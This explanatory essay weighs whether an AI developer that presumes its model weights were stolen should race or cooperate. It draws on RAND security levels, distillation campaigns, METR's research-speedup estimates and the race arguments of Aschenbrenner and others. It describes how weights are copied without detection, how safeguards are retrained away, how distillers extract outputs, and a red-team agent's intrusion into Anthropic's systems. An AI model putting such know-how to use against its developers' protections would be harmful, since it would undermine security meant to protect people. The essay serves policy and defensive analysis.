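# If a rival may already have stolen an AI model, should its developer race or cooperate?

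## What does it mean to presume that a rival already has one's model?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models match or exceed the most advanced of their day. Its model weights, the numbers its models have learned in training, are among the most valuable things it owns. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A rival that copied them would have no reason to announce it, and the developer might never find out. A company or government can therefore decide to act as if a rival has the model, even though nobody has found a theft. This is presumed theft, and it can lead people to opposite recommendations. Some would race harder because the lead is gone, while others would seek agreement with the rival because secrecy no longer protects anything.

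### What a thief would take

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. The weights change throughout training, and developers save them at intervals as checkpoints. A thief who takes a checkpoint therefore gets the model as it was when that checkpoint was saved, and would have to steal again to get the results of later training.

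Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to have a model process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These prices are for 2023 models. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure it had before training began. The architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize and take with them, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

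A developer may not notice that its model has been stolen, because skilled intruders can copy the weights and leave without altering the original, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024. The developer also cannot get the copy back. Bengio and colleagues note that once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. They add that a thief can do the same with a stolen model and does not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

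Distillation differs from stealing a model's weights, though politicians often call it theft too. It means training one model on another's outputs, without needing access to its weights. As Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the distiller sends prompts through the model's public interface and trains on the answers. The practice is common. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. A rival's model that answers suspiciously like one's own is weak evidence of stolen weights, since distillation would produce the same resemblance.

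A rival can also steal the methods by which a developer trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with the theft of weights. A rival that steals weights immediately has a model it can run without further research, while one that steals methods can use them to build successive generations of models, provided it has the chips, data and engineers. The study gives the hypothetical example of an adversary obtaining the technique of training models on human feedback before its inventors published it. The adversary would not have gained a new model that day, but it would have had an advantage in every model it trained from then on.

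Methods also leak more easily than weights. Weights sit in large files on a limited number of servers, while a training trick may exist in code, documents and several people's memories, and someone can pass it on in casual conversation. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, but a developer could have lost either one and kept the other. "They have our model" describes only the loss of the weights.

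### How well developers guard their weights

RAND's report defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Most of the field now uses these levels.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders |
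| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can each mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

At SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers and tracks the copies on its network. This level includes no measures against disloyal employees, whom RAND considers one of the largest remaining risks at that level. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The abstract of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes SL5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, so a company cannot test its defenses against them by reading about known attacks.

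Little has been published about the security levels of leading developers. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few beginning on SL4. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and noted that no company states its level publicly. Bengio and colleagues found that some companies commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. These commitments are weaker evidence than inspections would be, and levels may have risen since Thiergart spoke. But neither source puts any developer near SL5, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. If the rival is a leading state that badly wants a particular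 model, it seems safer to assume that it could steal the model.

### The public record, and what silence is worth

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but models had leaked. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, and cites models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

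The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then came in October 2026, when Fireworks AI, which runs and customizes models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals got in through a cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and obtained billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, that data included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also lists model weights among the data affected. So outsiders have now gained access to closed weights, but the weights were from unfinished models and held by a hosting company. No theft of a leading developer's own weights had become public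 by early December 2026.

That silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A theft becomes public only if the developer notices it and someone then discloses it. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Fireworks intruders were easier to catch because they ran their own computing jobs on the company's machines, and the company detected them the same day.

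A small calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose a developer thinks it as likely as not that a rival has copied its weights, and that such a theft would have a 90% chance of raising no alarm. Suppose also that the alarm never sounds without a theft. The developer has heard nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theft is now

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%.

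Hearing no alarm has moved the estimate by less than three percentage points. Even that overstates the change, because real alarms sometimes sound when nothing has been stolen. If a company without a theft had a 10% chance of a false alarm, silence would be equally likely whether or not the model had been stolen, and the estimate would stay at 50%.

The same arithmetic doesn't justify certainty that the theft has happened. A developer who began with an estimate of 5% ends at about 4.5%. Silence barely changes the estimate, so the result depends almost entirely on the starting estimate and the chance of detection. Developers have some control over detection. RAND notes that frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to spot than most stolen secrets. Better monitoring would also make a quiet year more informative. If it cut the chance of missing a theft from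 90% to 50%, silence would lower the 50% estimate to 33%. With a 10% chance of a miss, the estimate would fall to 9%.

People outside the company are less able to tell whether its model has been stolen, because they depend on what it tells them. In October 2026, outside researchers used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, as summarized in AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said that they had not reached source code or weights, and that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before they reported it. A foreign government or a competitor cannot check these claims, though there is no particular reason to doubt them.

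The starting estimate has to come mainly from what a rival can do and what it wants. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gave the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reasons pointing both ways in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). Lohn testified that China's motives for stealing models had been limited but were growing. The best models had begun to give an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, from general release, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. But Chinese developers compete more on cheap and widely available models than on having the most capable one, and the Chinese authorities have reason to fear hidden triggers in a foreign model. These reasons don't give a probability of theft, but they do suggest that being able to steal a model isn't enough to show that a rival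 has done so.

### Three meanings of the presumption

"We should presume that they have it" can be an estimate of probability, a rule for security staff or an assumption for planning strategy, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

If the statement "a rival already has our model" is meant as a probability, it expresses a belief about how likely that is. The probability may be 5% or 80%, and it should change with the evidence. Holding that belief doesn't commit anyone to a particular action.

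Security staff mean something else by this presumption. They "assume breach", which means designing every system as if an intruder were already inside. RAND's rule for SL3, that one must assume attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, comes close to this. In practice, assuming breach leads to two independent layers of defence, few people with access to the weights, decoys that expose intruders and regular searches for signs of compromise. A company can sensibly do all this while thinking a theft unlikely, because the measures limit the damage if one happens. Assuming breach makes sense only if there is still something to protect.

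The strategic premise reverses that last point. The leaders of a company or a government plan as if the rival were already running the model, and set budgets, release dates and diplomacy to match. It is then largely too late to guard the stolen checkpoint against that rival, though the developer can still protect it from other possible thieves and protect later checkpoints from everyone. So a security chief who tells the board to assume breach is not telling it that the rival has the model. A probability of 47% is not enough to decide whether to adopt the strategic premise, because the decision also depends on how harmful it would be to be wrong in each direction.

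A strategic premise must also name the rival. The obvious one is a state, whose intelligence services can mount the attacks that SL4 and SL5 address and whose government can sign a treaty. The rival may also be a foreign company, though the distinction between company and state is not always clear. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Or the rival may be a competitor in the same country, as xAI is to OpenAI. A developer can sue a domestic competitor, and their shared government could impose limits on both, whereas two rival states have no common government to do so.

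### Two opposite conclusions

The argument for racing is that theft can erase a developer's lead. A developer that is ahead can spend some of its time on testing and safeguards, because nobody else can yet release anything comparable. If a rival has the same weights, that lead is gone, and the rival may use each month of caution to build on the copy and pull ahead. The developer can still make the next model, so on this argument it should make it sooner. A company would shorten testing and put more computing power into the next training run. A government would provide its own developers with money, chips and electricity, and remove some of the rules that slow them down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage and make race dynamics worse.

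A developer keeps its model secret to deny it to others, but secrecy slows its work and creates distrust. If the rival already has the model, keeping that model secret from the rival no longer helps. Both sides also run the same system, with the same flaws, and would suffer from the same accidents, so they have less to hide and more reason to cooperate. Companies could share what they know about the model's failures. Governments could agree on limits for future models and on ways to verify that each side complies. *AI Security Priorities* suggests using hardware that keeps weights in its custody, so that a state could make commitments about where its models run and who has access to them, and others could check those commitments.

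## How much of a lead does one stolen copy give away?

A developer's lead over a rival comes from its model weights, training methods, data, computing power, skilled staff and users. A rival that steals a checkpoint gets the weights and very little else. That can still erase most of the lead for a time, because the rival now has a model as good as the developer's was on the day of the theft. How quickly the developer regains its lead depends mainly on its other advantages.

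### What the thief does not get

Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it. He adds that if the developer trained the model on internal documents, a thief could extract trade secrets by questioning it. A reader replied that current models probably weren't trained on such secrets. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too, so the loss of the weights alone is the mildest case.

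Developers behave as if their methods are worth hiding. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Stealing a model doesn't give the thief the computing power to use it as heavily as its developer does. Running a single copy takes little computing power, but developers run their models on an enormous scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rough estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. A thief with few chips could therefore get far less work out of the same model.

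The victim also keeps its staff. Lohn told the US-China commission that China has benefited from stealing blueprints, but that it is more helpful to steal the knowledge that turns them into working systems. In Lohn's example, keeping a lithography machine that prints advanced chips running takes decades of experience, which teams of engineers carry in their heads. But companies that adopt AI agents are recording more of this knowledge digitally, where a thief can copy it. Staff can also take their knowledge elsewhere. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in August 2026, Elly Rostoum describes how Yang Zhilin took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google Brain and Meta, then went home to Beijing and founded Moonshot AI.

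A rival that steals a model's weights would still find it hard to take the developer's users. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match the developer's prices. Selling access would also risk exposing the theft, because a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspicious service.

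The victim doesn't necessarily lead in putting AI to use, however. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the race into computing power, models and applications. It expects China to be strongest in applications because China already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing. If China used a stolen model in factories and drones while the American original mostly answered customers' questions, the older copy might be more useful.

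### What the thief can do with the copy

The simplest thing a thief can do with a stolen model is run it. If the model is already on sale, this gives the thief little more than a subscription would, apart from privacy and freedom from the developer's restrictions. Banerjee adds that a thief who removed the safeguards could use the copy for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. The developer's later progress does not remove this danger, because a model that could help someone make a weapon on the day of the theft can still do so two years later, when the developer may be several generations ahead.

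The thief can also use the copy to produce training material for its own models. Distillers already train on a model's outputs without having its weights, so their results give some idea of what a stolen copy would add. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the core of the accused Chinese companies' development strategy and report that it gives them "significantly shorter AI development timelines" at lower cost. The agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also consider DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

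*Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) explains what a weaker developer gets from a stronger model. The developer can have the stronger model write new training examples, copy its step-by-step reasoning, or use it to remove errors from existing data. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's answers during training. Grading is especially useful for tasks that are hard to check, such as converting a whole codebase to another programming language without losing any features.

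Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three Chinese companies. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the fine-tuning dataset for DeepSeek's R1 model had 6.4 billion tokens. If the three companies shared the tokens equally, each got about 8 to 21 times as many as the R1 dataset had.

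Nobody has measured how much the distilled data helped. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without that data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It infers the benefit mainly from how much companies invest in distillation, since they would be unlikely to spend so much in a highly competitive market on something that did not work. Others dispute the whole account. Rostoum reports that NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies rejected the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material.

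A thief with the weights could do everything a distiller does, and more easily. The developer could not block its accounts, hide the model's reasoning or feed it altered answers, which the three agencies recommend doing to suspected distillers. But the thief would have to run the model on its own chips, while a distiller uses the developer's. CNAS counts this among the main attractions of distillation for Chinese developers, who are short of computing power. So a rival that already distills the model may gain less from stealing the weights than one would expect.

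Using the copy as research labor could be worth much more. The thief would have it write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train AI. Banerjee therefore considers an unreleased model the most valuable target. In Banerjee's hypothetical example, OpenAI has a model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that stole it could speed up its own research just as much and would find it much easier to overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks a model without this ability is worth much less, especially if free models are only a couple of months behind it. Another state might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee doubts even that. Banerjee describes the post that makes these arguments as hastily written.

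Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, puts more weight on chips. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, written after DeepSeek's releases of early 2025, Greenblatt expected China to steal important early models, including some that could fully replace human experts. Greenblatt expected that when AI makes research labor ten times as productive, developers would still be at security level 3 (SL3) or lower, which a determined state could easily defeat, and that security would hold only for AI far beyond human ability.

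Greenblatt argues that once both sides have the same models, they will differ mainly in how much computing power they have, how long they take to adapt, and how well they use their AI. Computing power matters most, because the AI itself can help each side adapt faster and use it better. Export controls would then have to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

### A worked example

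A simple calculation shows how these parts fit together. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose the victim starts 6 units of capability ahead and advances 1 unit a month, while the thief advances 0.6. The thief copies the victim's latest checkpoint and needs two months to adapt it, which means getting it running well on its own chips and with its own software. From then on it builds on the copy at its usual pace. The gap *t* months after the theft, once the copy is in service, is

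gap = victim's pace × *t* − thief's pace × (*t* − adaptation time).

When the copy enters service, the gap is 2 units, because the victim has kept working for two months. Twelve months after the theft, the gap is 12 − 0.6 × 10 = 6 units, the same as before the theft. Without the theft, it would have grown to 10.8 units, so the thief is still 4.8 units better off, equal to eight months of its own work.

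If the stolen model also speeds up the thief's research, the victim regains its lead more slowly. A thief advancing 0.9 units a month is only 3 units behind after a year. To catch up by then, it would have to advance 1.2 units a month, which is twice its original pace and faster than the victim's.

A thief that stole one copy may steal more. If it steals a new checkpoint every six months, the gap shrinks to 2 units each time it starts using a new copy and grows to 4.4 units before it starts using the next.

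| Case | Gap when a copy enters service | Widest gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One theft, thief advances 0.6 a month | 2 units (2 months) | 6 units (6 months) after a year |
| One theft, copy lifts thief to 0.9 | 2 units (2 months) | 3 units (3 months) after a year |
| Theft every six months | 2 units (2 months) | 4.4 units (4.4 months) |
| Theft every six months, victim speeds up to 1.5 | 3 units (2 months) | 8.4 units (5.6 months) |

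In the last case, the victim has sped up by 50%. The gap in capability now cycles between 3 and 8.4 units, so the victim is much further ahead on average. But each new stolen copy still cuts the thief's lag to two months, because a faster victim also leaves better checkpoints to steal. The speedup helps the victim a lot if it wants to outperform the thief, but it may not give the victim any more time to test each model before the thief has an equal one.

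If better security makes the thief wait a year between thefts, with the victim back at its original pace, the gap cycles between 2 and 6.8 units. If the thief still steals every six months but needs four months instead of two to adapt each copy, the gap cycles between 4 and 6.4 units.

### How far behind are rivals now?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a public measure of how far followers trail the leading companies. Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 days had passed and its weights had not changed. A stolen checkpoint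 would fall further behind in the same way until the thief improved it.

Other models trailed by more. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average lag of about four months, and in April Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind. Rostoum wrote that Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's most advanced system, but that is hard to reconcile with Raschka's figure of 95 days.

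These figures suggest that the best Chinese developers move faster than 0.6 times the leader's pace. At that pace, a follower would fall almost five months further behind every year, but the lag at release has mostly stayed between two and six months since 2024. Distillation may be part of the reason, since a follower can learn from each new model the leader releases.

A rival also gains less from a theft if it is already close behind. Suppose a rival is three months behind, advances as fast as the leader and needs two months to adapt a stolen copy. If it steals a model on release day, it ends up two months behind, a gain of one month. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, the rival is really six months behind, and stealing the latest internal model gains it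 four months.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The best evidence on research speed comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

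The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main figure as a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

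Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. In September, the company said that its model Claude led about a quarter of its AI R&D work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

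According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment by having it choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choices were at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025, and 64% by April 2026. Someone who stole the weights would get this judgment too.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra works with 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that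 these matter equally:

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments).

Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast with the same chips takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labor. Since easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra guesses that today's uplift is about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. Such self-reports deserve some suspicion because people also use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, as Redwood Research warned in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026).

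If Cotra is right, Anthropic has already reached the tenfold stage at which Greenblatt expected weights to be easy to steal. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A thief may therefore already be able to get a model that can do useful research.

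Cotra's formula also implies that Banerjee's fivefold speedup, if it applies to labor, would make the thief's overall progress less than twice as fast. Five times the labor on the same chips makes methods improve √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. Cotra assumes that better methods account for only half to two thirds of normal progress, so overall progress becomes 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. The thief in the worked example would go from 0.6 units a month to about 1, the same pace as the victim, so it would stop falling behind but would not overtake the victim unless the victim slowed down.

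Even this may overstate the thief's gain. A rival with good models of its own already uses them for research, so it gains only as much as the stolen copy improves on them. The rival also needs enough chips to get as much work out of the copy as the developer gets out of the original.

### Do more chips preserve the lead?

Greenblatt and Rostoum both expect the side with more computing power to stay ahead when models are otherwise equal. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, an advantage equivalent to one to two years. Under Cotra's formula, a thief with the same model and as much labor as the victim, but a tenth of the computing power, finds better methods at √0.1, or about 32%, of the victim's speed. AI labor also needs chips, so if most of the research labor comes from AI and the thief can run only a tenth as many copies, its speed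 falls to about 10% of the victim's.

But China's best public models are only a few months behind America's, and an American advantage in computing power worth one to two years should have kept them further back. The estimate of American computing power may be too high, or the leading companies may be much further ahead in private than in public. Distillation could also explain the small gap, because a follower that learns from the leader's models needs fewer experiments and doesn't have to make all the same discoveries itself. More chips would then help the leader discover things first but wouldn't prevent the follower from staying close behind.

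Overtaking the leader is harder than keeping up, because the follower has to find methods that the leader has not. It therefore needs chips to run its own experiments, as well as a stolen model that can do research. On present evidence, such a model seems more likely to help a rival short of chips keep up than to put it ahead. That could change if AI becomes good enough at research to need far fewer experiments, or if the rival gets more chips.

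Governments have more influence over the supply of chips than developers do. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. A proposal to sell China advanced chips would have cut the ratio to about 2. By the same calculation, a thief with the victim's model would then have 50% to 71% of the victim's research speed, compared with 10% to 32% at a ratio of 10. The United States loosened its export controls in late 2025, but Lohn testified in April 2026 that China had reportedly not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Rostoum thinks the controls gain only a handful of years in any case.

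Theft by a domestic competitor would be different, because two American companies may have similar data centers and export controls don't apply between them. If one stole the other's best research model, it could run as many copies and test as many ideas, though its staff and methods might still hold it back.

How much a stolen copy helps a rival with fewer chips depends mostly on how far a shortage of experiments slows down a research team that has plenty of AI labor. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic has far more chips than a typical thief would. It also redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, Mowshowitz notes, so it can judge what a stolen copy would be worth to a rival with fewer chips better than any outside government can.

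## Why might presumed theft be a reason to race harder?

The argument for racing after a presumed theft has four premises:

1. The rival has the developer's current model.
2. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is.
3. The rival will not steal new progress as fast as the developer makes it.
4. The rival will not speed up in reply.

If all four are true, the developer has lost much of its lead but can win it back by working faster.

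Some prominent investors have taken the theft for granted. Marc Andreessen likened the security of American AI labs to Swiss cheese and assumed that China was downloading all their research and code every night (Fortune, 2024). His business partner, Ben Horowitz, wrote in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026) that keeping secrets had always been "a delusion", because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. The nationality of a company's staff is not evidence of theft. Horowitz also concluded that America should compete with open models, rather than that it should race harder. Even someone who is sure of the theft therefore needs the other three premises to conclude that the developer should race.

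### Secure the labs, then run

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of an American lead in AI, wanted to stop leaks from the labs first. In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, his greatest fear was that China would steal a model able to do AI research just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. China could then start its own intelligence explosion. The United States would lose its lead and have to race through the most dangerous stage of AI development with no time for safety.

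Aschenbrenner thus expected a theft to force a race, but saw that race as a disaster to prevent. Others hoped America could let its secrets leak and stay ahead by being faster in other ways. Aschenbrenner thought this far too risky, because China might build larger data centers and take fewer precautions. Even if America stayed ahead, a lead of one or two years would leave room for safety work, but a lead of one or two months would not. Leaks would also help Russia, Iran and North Korea. He thought American labs would do better to work at 90% of their speed and keep their secrets than to work at full speed and have everything stolen.

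A second essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that the leader could use part of its lead to pause, perhaps for six months during the intelligence explosion, and make sure its systems were safe. Aschenbrenner did not expect a treaty to survive a close race, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. He concluded that America should offer China a deal only once it was clearly going to win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

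Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, also favors a long lead. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, cutting off China's access to American chips in foreign data centers, and curbing distillation. China would then match a 2028 American breakthrough only in 2029 or 2030. If the two countries were nearly even, companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments might avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that two evenly matched countries would both find it rational to keep pushing ahead unless they had very strong evidence of danger.

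The paper does not consider the theft of model weights, which could quickly erase much of such a lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, compared the company's views to religious dogma and accused it of ignoring contrary evidence.

By September 2026, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies made commitments of their own that month, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. America can slow down and still extend its lead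 if export controls slow China by more than America slows itself.

### Does a longer lead decide the outcome?

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's, and even a few months might be decisive.

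The Gulf War shows what a lead of decades can do, but it doesn't show that AI would turn a lead of a few months into one of decades. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that the leader may need to be many steps ahead. For example, a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one that is only slightly behind. The paper also cites the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which better AI cannot produce without factories. Anthropic itself rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest, in which a country with weaker models could come out ahead by putting them to use faster.

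If only a long lead is decisive, repeated theft makes racing less worthwhile. In the worked example of a thief that takes a new copy every six months, a victim that sped up by 50% was never more than 5.6 months ahead. That is less than half the shortest lead Anthropic wants, and too short for the six-month pause Aschenbrenner had in mind. Racing might still help if a few months were decisive, or if the developer could stop further thefts.

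### Can the next model stay secret if the last one did not?

A developer that believes a rival has stolen its current model has good reason to expect the rival to steal the next one too. The weakness that let the thief in may still be there, and a developer that only presumes a theft does not know what to fix. The next model might be safe if the theft was a one-off, perhaps by an employee who has since left, or if the company has improved its security. Otherwise, presumed theft is a reason to improve security before spending more on research that may also leak.

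State-proof security would take years. Aschenbrenner thought it would require new hardware and very different data centers. Lisa Thiergart said in *Security* that a task force of about 40 people from across the industry aimed to give American labs the option of reaching SL5 within three years. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which drew on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, concluded that building and securing a US national project "wouldn't be easy". A developer that starts racing now would therefore spend much of the race without adequate defenses.

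Security also slows the developer, possibly by much more than Aschenbrenner's 10%. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, security strong enough to keep out states would slow both safety research and capabilities research a lot. Whether the developer can accept even a 10% slowdown depends on how fast the thief now advances. Suppose the victim in the worked example is 2 units ahead when the stolen copy enters service, and then adopts security that stops all further theft but slows it from 1 unit a month to 0.9. If the thief advances 0.6 units a month, the gap grows to 5.6 units in a year. But if the stolen model has raised the thief's pace to 0.9, the gap stays at 2, and the victim doesn't regain its old lead.

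A company that slows down alone to improve its security may lose ground to competitors at home. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons because each lab has a commercial reason to avoid the slowdown, though the country would be better off if every lab accepted it. A government can solve the problem by imposing the same security rules on all of them. A single company has less reason than a government to secure first and then race.

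Securing the weights does not stop distillation either. A developer could prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the revenue that helps pay for the next one.

### Will the rival speed up too?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race had begun to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers published the weights of many frontier models. They also cited a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. If China was not racing, an American sprint could persuade it to start. *Against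 Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 reply to the essays, had already argued that the essays made the dangerous world they described more likely.

The evidence has since become more mixed. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that Beijing had put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private. Both would be consistent with a race, but Anthropic was arguing for an American lead, and neither shows how China would respond if the United States sped up.

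A rival that cannot keep up might also use force. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for any American project to build superintelligence. If China can spy on the project, it may keep pace. If it cannot spy on the project and believes superintelligence would leave it defenseless, it has a reason to attack American data centers or chip factories before the project succeeds. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict limited.

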